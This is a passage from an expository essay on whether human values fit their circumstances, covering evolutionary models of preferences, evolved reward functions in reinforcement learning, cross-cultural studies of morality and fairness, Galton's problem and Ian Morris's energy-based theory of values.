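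The last condition matters for anyone who wants to know what people value. In this game, every *k* above 1/3 produces the same behaviour and the same fitness, so a person with *k* = 0.4 behaves exactly like one with *k* = 1. The theory predicts that *k* will be 0.5 when assortment is 0.5, but selection in the helping game alone couldn't keep it there. Selection could narrow *k* down only if people also faced other costs and benefits. A game with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.45 would eliminate values of *k* below 0.45, and one with a ratio of 0.55 would eliminate values above 0.55.

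Even the form of the preference is uncertain. An altruist who adds half of the other person's payoff to his own also helps in this game, since 3 × 0.5 is greater than 1. He and a homo moralis with *k* = 0.5 would act differently in a stag hunt. Suppose each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, worth 1, or go after a stag, which is worth 3 to each if both go and nothing if only one does. If the other hunter is certain to hunt hare, the altruist does the same, because going after a stag alone would help nobody. The homo moralis goes after the stag anyway, since half of the 3 he would get if everyone did so is more than the 1 he gets from a hare. Alger reports experiments that can distinguish the two motives.

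Assortment can come from family life or from the way people acquire their values. In the working version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate that assortment is 1/2 between full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, and 1/4 between half-siblings. If each child takes a parent's values with probability *v* and otherwise copies a random adult, assortment between full siblings falls to *v*²/2. With *v* = 0.8 this is 0.32, so learning values outside the family can make assortment just too low for siblings to help each other in the game above.

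The same paper describes hunting teams whose members learned their values in the camps where they grew up. Alger and Weibull's migrants keep those values, so the more young men move away before joining a team, the lower the assortment. Hadza newcomers, however, adjust their sharing to the norm of the camp. If they also adopted local values, people in the same camp could be alike however often they moved, and the Hadza's mobility would not necessarily make generosity unlikely.

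Alger and Weibull also expect the same person to be more moral in some settings than in others, for instance generous within the family and selfish in an anonymous market. They argue that homo moralis would behave broadly as people do in experiments, giving money to strangers and contributing to shared funds. But *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if the payoffs are sums of money, homo moralis cares only about outcomes, which fails to explain several regularities found in experiments. For example, homo moralis would not give more just because someone described the same choice differently.

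### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull's model takes assortment as given, but people often choose whom to work with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let any two people leave their current partners for each other if both would do better. They found that selfish preferences and efficient preferences, which aim at the highest total payoff for the pair, can each fail.

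To see why, suppose pairs of people collect shellfish from a boat. If one steers and the other dives, the steerer gets 5 and the diver gets 1. If both try to steer or both dive, they get 2 each. Two selfish people will both try to steer, because steering gets a person more whatever the other does, so they get 2 each. Two efficient people, who care only about the total, will divide the work and average 3 each. But efficient people don't mind always being the one who dives, so a selfish person paired with one can steer every time and get 5.

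Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. *Morally constrained selfish* people insist first on the most productive arrangement, and only then on getting as much as they can for themselves. If one of them is always left to dive, he can leave, find another like himself and toss a coin to decide who steers, which gives each 3 on average. *Parochial efficient* people also want the highest total for the pair, but they get satisfaction only from working with their own kind. They therefore pair up with one another, and outsiders can't exploit them.

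When preferences are hidden, only parochial preferences are still guaranteed to do at least as well as their rivals. A morally constrained person who proposes a coin toss may attract a selfish partner who intends to steer no matter how the coin lands. That would risk the productive arrangement the morally constrained person cares about most, so he may stay where he is. A parochial person gets nothing from working with outsiders, so he has no such reason to stay.

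Homo moralis would do less well in the boat. He asks "what if everyone did this?", which rules out always steering and always diving, because two partners who did the same thing would get only 2 each. The best rule both could follow separately is to each toss a coin, which averages 2.5, while partners who share one coin average 3. Wang and Wu also found that no fixed weighting of selfishness and efficiency succeeds in every game. Their results depend on people being able to find new partners without losing anything, which is hard to imagine in a camp of thirty people. Still, they show that a preference for one's own group can spread because it protects cooperation within the group, even if harming outsiders brings no advantage.

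### Why people want food and company

The models so far have treated fitness as something people can aim at, but people mostly want food, status, sex or company, and many who want these things don't want children. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson asked why evolution produced wants at all, when it could have produced fixed responses. He answered that a fixed response works only in situations that ancestors met often enough for selection to shape it. Someone who values outcomes, such as a full stomach, can try unfamiliar actions and repeat the ones that lead to those outcomes.

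*Information, Evolution and Utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) offers an explanation of why people want things other than offspring. If people understood perfectly how their actions affected reproduction, a desire for offspring would be enough. They don't, and they can't easily learn it from experience. Someone who eats an unfamiliar root finds out within minutes how it tastes and within a day whether it made him ill. But its effect on how many children he raises takes years to appear, and by then thousands of other events have affected the number too. Selection can build up this information over many generations and leave people with a liking for whatever usually led to more surviving children.

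Selection can't give a hunter knowledge of where the game is today or which neighbour is in a bad mood. It can give him a desire for meat, and he has to find out those details himself. The desire persists where meat no longer helps him, which is how a mismatch can arise. On this account, a person's values fit an environment only to the extent that the things he wants were correlated with reproduction in the past.

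### Rewards that evolved in computers

Computer scientists have tested a version of this idea with artificial learners. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those followed by high reward. The *reward function* sets the reward, a number, for each state or action. In an early study, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked which reward function would give a learner the highest fitness.

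In one experiment, the learner moved around a small grid with two boxes. It could eat only in the moment after opening a closed box, and its fitness was the amount it ate in its lifetime. The researchers tested many reward functions. In one version of the environment, the boxes contained food throughout the learner's life, while in another they were empty for the first half. A learner rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from while the boxes were empty. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the learner was practised at it by the time food appeared. The researchers compared this to play, which can be useful later although it brings no benefit at the time.

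The 2009 paper *Where Do Rewards Come From?* described a learner that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its fitness depended only on hunger, but it did best with a reward function that also took account of thirst. In both of the paper's experiments, the best reward function took account of things that didn't directly affect fitness, because they helped a learner with limited time and knowledge find out what did.

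Sorg, Singh and Lewis examined the learner's limits more closely in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). A program that could plan perfectly would do best if its reward were the fitness that the researchers wanted it to achieve. One that could plan only a few steps ahead could do better with a different reward that compensated for this limit. Two kinds of learner in the same environment may therefore need different values, depending on what each can work out for itself, which makes it difficult to infer values from circumstances alone.

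Singh and his colleagues searched for the best reward, whereas David Ackley and Michael Littman had earlier let rewards evolve in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). They simulated a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and creatures that could starve, be eaten or reproduce. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed the same for life. The other determined its actions and changed through learning, so that actions followed by a better rating became more likely. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than those that could do only one.

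Ackley and Littman then looked at which genes stayed the same over time. Early on, selection preserved genes that made creatures judge plants to be good, because creatures with this liking learned to approach them. Later, creatures were born with a tendency to approach plants, so selection did less to preserve the liking, and it could change. An observer would have seen creatures walking towards food in both periods, even though their inherited values might have been quite different in the second.

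Later studies used more capable learners. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), had a program improve a reward function over many simulated lifetimes. These rewards led learners to explore and to look again when the value of objects changed. They also helped new learners whose controls worked differently, which a fixed set of actions could not have done. This supports Robson's view of why wants are useful. Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), found that learners often did better when their reward depended on how an outcome compared with their expectations and aspirations. Some of these learners gathered more but were less satisfied with it. If human rewards work similarly, lasting discontent could help make people good at finding food or status.

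### Models and the four tests

A model can supply a mechanism and a prediction about different circumstances, which are two of the four things an explanation by fit needs. The game above, for example, predicts that helping will disappear when assortment falls below 1/3. A model can also specify what would count against it, but only data can show whether that has happened. Independent measures of values and circumstances have to come from outside the model.

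Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, illustrate the problem with explaining choices without independent measurements. As in the earlier example of steady workers and risk-takers, they start from the idea that a lineage can lose more in bad generations than it gains in good ones. They conclude that people should avoid risk when much is at stake and become nearly indifferent to it when little is. They apply this to a well-known puzzle. In a survey, 82% of people preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble that offered slightly more on average but carried a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, which is inconsistent with the first choice under standard theory. Fan and his colleagues explain the change by how much attention people give to each choice. For someone whose starting wealth is equivalent to $14,000,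 attention on a scale from 0 to 1 must be above 0.843 in the first case and below it in the second. But they infer these levels from the same choices they are trying to explain. To test the explanation, they would need to measure attention separately and then predict what people would choose.

Another model of attitudes to risk seems to make a wrong prediction. In *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population*, Pulcu (2017) simulated competition between strategies for choosing gambles in 10,000 changing environments. With 15 strategies, risk-neutral ones took over in about half of the environments and risk-seeking ones in nearly all the rest. With 480 strategies, selection favoured seeking risk. Experiments consistently find that people avoid risk. Either human evolution didn't resemble the simulation, or something else made people cautious. Fan and his colleagues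 also start from selection but reach a different result, so a model that predicts a value is weak evidence unless researchers have checked its assumptions about the environment.

Testing the theory of homo moralis would require measuring how often people meet others who share their values, without inferring it from how much they help. Alger and Weibull suggest estimating *k* from the choices of anonymous partners in laboratory games and checking whether differences between groups of participants match differences in their cultures and social conditions. Researchers would need games with several ratios of cost to benefit, because a single helping game shows only whether *k* is above or below one threshold. If *k* were no higher in communities with high assortment than in communities where strangers mix freely, that would count against the theory.

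## Comparisons between societies

Testing a theory of fit requires comparing people who live in different circumstances. Anthropologists have described several hundred societies, from foraging bands to modern states, in enough detail to compare them. If circumstances shape values, societies should share the values that arise from problems they all face and differ in those that arise from problems only some of them face.

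### What almost every society praises

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the prediction about shared values. Their theory, *morality-as-cooperation*, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because rivals can avoid a damaging fight by displaying their strength and giving way to whoever is stronger. The theory predicts that no society will regard any of the seven as morally bad.

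The researchers took a random sample of 60 societies, from six regions of the world, from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded those again, and the three then discussed their disagreements. They ended with 962 observations of a society judging one of the seven behaviours.

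In 961 of the paragraphs, the judgment was favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed they were not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, however, recorded respect for property.

The coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society. They found property in 54 of the 60 societies, but the division of disputed resources in only nine. That last figure is low partly because ethnographers often reported that people praised sharing, but the coders left this out because they could seldom tell whether the sharing was with relatives, friends or everyone. A forager's duty to share meat could easily be missing from the count. The coders also found more of the values in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests that many of the missing values were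 present but unrecorded. Databases of this kind have other weaknesses, including unrepresentative samples and outdated categories, according to *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on beliefs about divine punishment.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by analysing texts by computer. They compiled lists of words for each value and its opposite, such as "gallant" and "cowardly" for heroism, and counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as about ethics. To check the method, they compared its results with the earlier hand coding of the original 60 societies.

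| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The word counts mostly overstate how often values appear. Of 2,436 paragraphs from the original societies, human readers had found family values in 138. The program correctly picked out 110 of these but also flagged 469 others. Alfano and his colleagues argue that the error should be about the same in the new societies, so the true frequencies there are probably close to those in the original 60. That is reasonable, but the larger study's accuracy then depends on the smaller one. Word counts also cannot confirm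 that people approve of cooperation, because a paragraph that condemns helping one's family scores the same as one that praises it.

Alfano and colleagues' spot checks are more informative. They found admiration for daring theft among the Bedouin, Greek herders, the Pashtun and the Wogeo of New Guinea, so the Chuuk are not unique. They also found an ethnographer's report that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Their heroes are healers. The !Kung case suggests that a society can do without one of the seven values, but it is not a counterexample to the theory, because the !Kung do not condemn courage.

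### Whether the result follows from the definition

To judge whether a society considered cooperation moral, the coders looked for separate signs of approval, such as a description of the behaviour as right, virtuous or a duty. If they had defined "moral" as "cooperative", the finding that every society considers cooperation moral would have been true by definition. With their method, they could have found a society that condemned helping relatives, but they found none.

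Still, some of the descriptions made a favourable result very likely. The instructions allowed coders to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and "theft" already means taking something wrongly. Neutral descriptions would make a harder test. For example, a man who gives his nephew a job ahead of a better candidate is helping kin, but many people call it nepotism. If coders looked for neutrally described acts like this one, they might find more disapproval.

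Curry and colleagues answer the nepotism case by saying they expect people to condemn cooperation that comes at the expense of a larger form of cooperation, as when robbers loyally help each other rob a bank. They explain the Chuuk thief similarly, as a case where respect for dominance outweighed respect for property. These explanations are plausible, but unless someone decides beforehand which form of cooperation is larger, the theory can accommodate any condemnation.

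The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, asked what would falsify the theory. He pointed out that it is not enough to show that people moralise cooperation, because they might moralise other things too. People everywhere care how others treat the dead, and they condemn sexual acts that seem to have nothing to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they blamed for overgrazing and hunger, and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. The coders searched only for the seven cooperative values, so they could not have found out how much of morality lies outside them.

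In their reply, Curry and his colleagues agreed that areas of morality unrelated to cooperation would count against their theory, but doubted that these were such areas. They suggested that much of sexual morality concerns cooperation about sex. Infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement, and "poaching" someone's partner resembles theft. People might protect cows as members of the family, as a sign of group identity, out of gratitude for what they provide, or as a display of wealth.

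The four explanations for the taboo are of little use unless researchers can find out which is right. If the cow marks identity, the taboo should be strongest where Hindus live next to people who eat beef. If the cow displays wealth, rich households should observe the taboo more conspicuously than poor ones. Curry and his colleagues left these tests for later, but they made some riskier predictions, such as that people will not consider disgust at rotten food a moral matter, and that they will judge hitting someone differently in an assault, a punishment and a contest. Another approach begins with what people forbid and sorts it into categories afterwards. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* does this with lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, because existing theories may not cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies.

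Universal approval of a value would be weak evidence that circumstances shape values. If every society values returning favours, researchers cannot check whether societies without that value live in different circumstances. Morality-as-cooperation does predict that people will give priority to whichever kind of cooperation benefits them most, so societies should differ in which values they put first. Curry and his colleagues had the impression that some societies ranked family above the group and others did the reverse, but they had recorded only whether each value was present.

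The way a society got its food accounted for no more than about 2% of the variation in how often words for any value appeared in ethnographers' descriptions of it. If farming peoples prize obedience more than foragers do, words for deference should be more common in descriptions of farmers. They were only slightly more common, making up 0.21% of the words for intensive farmers and 0.18% for hunter-gatherers. This result counts against the idea but hardly refutes it, because how often an ethnographer mentions obedience is a crude measure of how much people care about it.

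### Games with strangers

Joseph Henrich and his colleagues measured differences between societies by having people play games for real money. Their first project, reported at length in 2005, used the *ultimatum game* in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. If people cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer, and the first would offer as little as possible. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga, forest gardeners in Peru, to more than half among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more, and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family.

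The Lamalera offers are what Alger's model would predict for whalers, whose efforts make each other's more productive, but a single society is weak evidence. Local customs also affected the game. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, people often turned down offers of more than half. The anthropologists connected these refusals with a custom that puts anyone who accepts a large gift in the giver's debt. An offer that would be generous in one society could therefore be a claim on the recipient in another.

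In the second project, Henrich and colleagues returned to five of these populations and added ten new ones (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010). The 2,148 participants included Hadza foragers, Siberian hunters and fishers, Kenyan herders, wage workers in Ghana's capital and residents of a town in Missouri. They played the ultimatum game and two others, with a day's local wage at stake. In the *dictator game*, the first player decides how to divide the money and the second has no say, so the first need not fear rejection. In the *third-party punishment game*, an onlooker can pay to punish the divider. If the sum is $100, the onlooker has $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from a divider who gave too little.

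The researchers wanted to know why people in large societies treat strangers fairly. One theory is that people mistakenly apply to strangers an inherited psychology suited to small groups of relatives and long-term partners. The other is that fairness to strangers is a learned norm that spread together with the institutions it supports. Trade with people one will never meet again is easier when both sides expect fair treatment, so societies with such norms could trade more, prosper and attract imitators. If the second theory is right, people who depend on markets should make higher offers to strangers.

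Henrich and colleagues measured each community's dependence on markets by the average share of calories that its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Missouri. People in communities where it was 20 percentage points higher offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the sum, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. Over the full range, that would be a difference of 10 to 17 points. Muslims and Christians offered about 6 to 10 points more than others, though this result was less certain in the dictator game.

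They also expected more punishment in larger communities. In a small camp, everyone soon hears who is mean and can refuse to help him. Gossip works less well among thousands of people, so fairness has to depend more on people who are willing to punish even when it leaves them worse off. Players from larger communities did punish more.

These findings are hard to reconcile with an inherited psychology that simply misfires among strangers, because it should misfire in much the same way everywhere. They are easier to explain if people learn how to treat strangers, or if inherited rules respond to local conditions, as behavioural ecologists suppose. The effect of religion is harder to judge because the Hadza, the only population in which nobody reported a world religion, were also the only one that bought no food. In every other population, at least 59% reported a world religion. The Au and the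 Tsimane of Bolivia help to separate the effects of religion and trade, because they bought hardly any food although everyone sampled followed a world religion.

Offers in these games show how people treat an anonymous stranger when cash is at stake, which is only part of valuing fairness. Henrich and his colleagues chose cash and anonymity to bring out the norms of the marketplace. A Hadza hunter who offers little may have no rule for such a situation, although his camp divides meat very equally. If the players were campmates dividing a carcass, the Hadza might well appear fairer than the Missourians.

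### Disease and strict norms

In 2008 Corey Fincher, Randy Thornhill, Damian Murray and Mark Schaller proposed that infectious disease produces collectivist values, meaning loyalty to the group, conformity and wariness of outsiders. Local customs about food and hygiene may protect people from local infections, and strangers may carry unfamiliar ones. If so, conformity would be more useful where disease is common. In their data, nations with more disease in the past tended to be less individualistic, with a correlation of about −0.7 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

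Michele Gelfand and her colleagues published a similar comparison of 33 nations in 2011. They distinguished *tight* cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, from *loose* ones. Nearly 7,000 people answered questions about how strict their country's norms were and what behaviour was acceptable in everyday places, such as whether one could sing in a library. Gelfand argues that tightness arises because groups under threat need to coordinate, and strict norms help them do it. After they allowed for national income, tightness correlated at nearly 0.8 with population density in 1500 and at roughly 0.4 with past disease. With only 33 nations, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.65, even if the nations were independent cases.

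Both explanations do well on the four tests. The circumstances are measured separately from the values, and each explanation specifies a mechanism. Each also predicts the values of nations not yet studied, and a failed prediction would count against it. But a correlation across nations supports these explanations only to the extent that each nation provides independent evidence.

### Galton's problem

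In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from others or inherited it from the same ancestors. Anthropologists still call this *Galton's problem*.

Suppose a researcher compares twelve societies and finds that six have a lot of disease and prize conformity, while the other six have little disease and don't prize conformity. If disease and conformity are unrelated and the societies are independent, the chance that the six conformist societies would be exactly the six with the most disease is 1 in 924. The researcher would feel justified in ruling out coincidence. But if the six conformist societies all descend from one people who settled in a wet lowland, the other six descend from a people who settled in dry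 hills, and each society kept its ancestors' values, then there are only two independent cases. The chance that the conformist people would be the one in the place with more disease is 1 in 2. If there were instead four founding peoples with three descendant societies each, and two of the peoples were conformist and two settled in places with a lot of disease, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 6.

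Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, estimated how much nations resemble those nearby and those with shared ancestry. They measured proximity by the distance between capitals and shared ancestry by the family tree of languages. Nations with related languages were similar in both individualism and tightness. Once they controlled for language, proximity explained no further similarity in tightness. Gelfand's 33 nations therefore provide fewer than 33 independent tests.

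The researchers then simulated data on 236 nations with two causally unrelated variables. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other in both variables, an ordinary analysis reported a relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, when the expected rate was 5%. When the resemblance came from shared ancestry, the figure was 36%. Common remedies did not help much. When neighbouring nations were strongly alike, controlling for latitude still left false results above 50%, and comparing nations only within the same continent left them at 35%. Methods that model the distances between nations directly reduced false results to 23%, and methods that model the relatedness of languages removed the excess due to ancestry.

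Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, Claessens and colleagues found that only 8% contained any analysis that controlled for connections between nations. They took 12 published correlations that they could reproduce and tested them again with controls for proximity and language. Six were no longer distinguishable from zero, including four of the six on economic development and two of the six on values. The researchers retested only the first and simplest correlation in each paper, so their results are a reason for caution about the literature but do not show whether any one theory is wrong.

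The disease hypothesis has been examined more thoroughly. Lindell Bromham and her colleagues reanalysed it in 2018 and found that the links between disease and both authoritarianism and democracy were weak or absent after allowing for relatedness and proximity. The link with collectivism was harder to dismiss, but disease predicted collectivism no better than climate, population size or biodiversity did. Hot, wet countries have more parasites, more bird species and, on average, lower incomes. Fincher's correlation of −0.7 therefore describes a real geographical pattern but gives little reason to single out disease as the cause.

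Galton's problem affects some comparisons more than others. It is most evident when researchers correlate national averages, such as levels of disease and individualism, according to *How culturally unique are pandemic effects?*. Henrich and his colleagues had hundreds of individual players, but they measured market integration as a community average, and had only 30 such averages for the dictator game. Four of their 15 populations lived in Kenya and two in Tanzania. Curry and his colleagues chose their 60 societies partly to avoid close relatives. Their finding that none condemned cooperation would be true however the societies were related. But if they all inherited their approval of reciprocity from the same distant ancestors, the finding would show that one solution lasted rather than that 60 societies found it independently.

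Statistical controls for shared ancestry can also remove part of the environment's effect. Suppose the lowland people in the example became conformist because disease made conformity useful, and their descendants stayed conformist because the lowlands were still unhealthy. The descendants would resemble each other partly because of disease, so a researcher who discounted everything they had in common would discount some of the effect of disease. The most useful cases are related peoples who moved to different environments. If some of the lowlanders' descendants had settled in the hills and become less conformist, while a branch of the hill people had moved to the lowlands and become more conformist, shared ancestry could not explain the change.

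### Which came first

Even when a correlation remains after all these controls, it can arise in several ways. People who depend on markets might make fairer offers because they learned to through trade. Their fairness might instead have come first and attracted traders, who prefer customers they can trust. Values would then have shaped circumstances, as in niche construction. A strong state might have produced both the markets and the fairness, by protecting merchants and by teaching children in school how to treat strangers. Fair-minded people might also have moved to the trading towns.

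Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, used the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups to try to narrow these possibilities. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helpful behaviour, guilt, shame, anger and moral duties to people in general. He also compared neighbouring groups, which are more likely to share a climate and a history, and used differences in market exposure that the groups' values were unlikely to have caused. He describes the evidence that markets caused these differences in morality as tentative.

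Comparing neighbouring groups makes it less likely that climate or distant history explains the differences in their folklore. But traders carry stories as well as goods, so a group on a trade route could have picked up tales about honest strangers from its visitors without becoming any more honest. It would help to know whether people in the same groups also behaved differently. Henrich's games measure behaviour, though for far fewer populations.

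A correlation can still count against a theory. If people who depended on markets had made lower offers, that would have been evidence against the idea that market norms spread along with trade, whichever came first. To choose between explanations that predict the same correlation, researchers need to know the order of events. If trade makes people fairer, offers in a remote village should rise in the years after a road brings buyers. If traders seek out fair people, the villages that later attract them should have been making higher offers before the road was built.

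## Historical evidence on changing and lasting values

Historical records can sometimes show whether circumstances or values changed first, and how long the other took to follow. Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist, tries to use them this way in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), which covers the last twenty thousand years. He starts with something he saw in 1982 in Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. One of Morris's fellow students asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thought the man might have been joking, but he still wanted to explain why the arrangement seemed natural in Assiros when it would have seemed selfish in Birmingham.

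### From energy to values

Morris argues that the way people get energy, including food, fuel and the work of animals, from their surroundings limits how many of them can live together. The size and density of the population then determine which kinds of social organisation work well. Values that support those kinds of organisation do better than others and spread.

Kasabov's review, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, summarises the energy figures and the attitudes that Morris thinks go with them.

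| Way of life | Energy per person per day (kcal) | Political and gender hierarchy | Wealth inequality | Violence between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 4,000–5,000 | Little | Disapproved of | Often accepted |
| Farming | 10,000–30,000 | Accepted as natural | Accepted as natural | Less accepted |
| Fossil fuels | Up to 230,000 | Disapproved of | Fairly well tolerated | Hardly accepted |

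*Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris, 2022) traces the top figure to the geoscientist Earl Cook, who estimated in 1971 that energy use had risen from about 2,000 kilocalories a day for the early human species *Homo habilis* to 230,000 for North Americans. Cook gave no sources. Morris made his own estimates for the last sixteen thousand years from archaeological remains, written records and observations of living peoples, and his results were close to Cook's. The estimates are rough, but the three ranges don't overlap, so moderate errors would not change their order.

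Foragers move around, so they can't accumulate much, and they can escape a bully by joining another camp. Foragers such as the Hadza also mock ambitious men to keep them in their place. Without a government to settle quarrels, people may accept that a man sometimes has to use force. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and large farming societies need many workers doing different jobs. Those who coordinate the work can command the rest, and they have reason to suppress feuds that interrupt it. Morris thinks industrial economies do better when people can move between jobs and use their own initiative, and a society that holds people back because of their birth or sex wastes their abilities.

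Nobody surveyed ancient farmers about their values, so Morris has to rely on indirect evidence. He uses archaeology and anthropologists' accounts of recent peoples to study foragers, and adds texts for most farming societies. Many of those texts come from people near the top of the hierarchy, who had reason to describe it as natural. The Humanist's review, also titled *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, raises the possibility that people who live under a king profess loyalty because it is safer, without ever wanting a king. If so, farming may have changed people's values much less than it changed what they dared to say.

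Morris has better data for the industrial world. He used the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, to compare each country's score on a scale from traditional to secular values with the share of its economy outside agriculture. Countries with a smaller share of agriculture tended to be more secular. The review essay *The Evolution of Value Systems* (Bisin, 2017) points out that this relationship explains only 24% of the variation between countries and depends on a few where agriculture makes up more than a fifth of the economy. Values vary widely among the rest, and many industrial countries remain traditional. Industry may help secular values spread, but the influence could also run the other way, since economists have evidence that certain institutions, and perhaps the values that support them, make countries industrialise.

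### Whether each age gets the thought it needs

Morris sums up his theory in the maxim that "each age gets the thought it needs". The Humanist's reviewer responded "Tautology alert!", though he took the maxim as a joke at the theory's expense. The maxim would be true by definition if the only way to find out what an age needed were to look at what people thought at the time.

The theory behind the maxim can pass some of the four tests. Morris estimates energy without looking at values. He proposes competition between societies, and between the people in them, as the mechanism, and he denies that farming forced anyone to accept hierarchy. In his reply to his critics, he wrote that societies that became more hierarchical "reaped rewards". He predicts that as economic power moves to Asia, Asian countries will adopt the liberal values that people call Western. His book covers only hierarchy and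 violence, and he says that evidence that other values don't follow the same pattern would count against his theory.

The word "needs" is ambiguous. Bisin observes that a society might outcompete its neighbours through a larger population, a stronger army or a greater surplus, and each could favour different institutions. Because Morris doesn't say which of these matters, he can find some advantage in almost any value that a successful society held. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, complains that Morris seldom matches specific features of the environment to specific values. Morris is mainly impressed by how much farming societies resemble each other, but Galton's problem applies to that resemblance too, because farmers often spread by migration and conquest.

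Classical Athens is the sharpest test of the theory. Although it was a farming society, its male citizens governed themselves as political equals, while keeping slaves and excluding women. In a response printed in the book, the classicist Richard Seaford objected that Athens challenges Morris's model rather than merely qualifying it. Morris treats trading cities such as Athens and Venice as exceptions that support the rule, because trade brought them extra energy, which let them develop more modern values early. Ranalli (2016) replies in *Fueling Value Change* that Morris never explains how imported potash or spices made people more egalitarian. Commerce could do this without any extra energy, since merchants benefit from social mobility, free discussion and laws that bind the powerful. Comparing trading cities that had little energy with farming states that had more would help separate the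 two explanations.

The historian Jonathan Spence found "a certain blandness" in the book, which conveys little of what it was like to live in any of its societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires. That is a good answer to Spence but a poor one to Seaford, because Athens is a counterexample that Morris's categories hide. The novelist Margaret Atwood noticed that Morris leaves out herders, a larger omission, which he acknowledged. Ranalli adds that herders with strict codes of honour conquered and ruled farming peoples from Egypt to China, so the rulers and the farmers in one society could hold quite different values.

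Seaford also accused Morris of making modern capitalism look natural by assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Morris dismissed the idea that ideology had so much power, and said that people learn from experience by using common sense. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, finds this reply as reductive as the theory, and also questions one of Morris's own examples. As a graduate student, Morris went to Kenya determined not to have servants the way colonial anthropologists had. He and his companion found they couldn't manage alone, and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris thought that being in a farming society had changed his values. Pitetti answers that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had depended on the labour of people in poor countries all along. Morris's values may not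 have changed, since someone who dislikes having servants may still hire them when the water is far away and wages are low.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected to the conclusions Morris drew from his history. She thinks moral progress is real, and asked whether he believed anything has real moral value. Morris holds that everyone shares a few evolved concerns, such as fairness and preventing harm, which people interpret differently depending on their way of life. He thinks philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time. Korsgaard could accept all of his explanation of why farmers approved of hierarchy and still think they were wrong to approve of it.

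Hanson accepts that competition could have shaped the values of foragers and farmers, who were poor enough for a small advantage to decide which groups survived. He doubts it explains industrial values. The industrial era has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, few rich societies have died out, and the low birth rates of industrial countries are hard to explain as an adaptation. He thinks people carry values that depend on wealth, and that the same individuals' values change as they become richer.

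### Growing up secure

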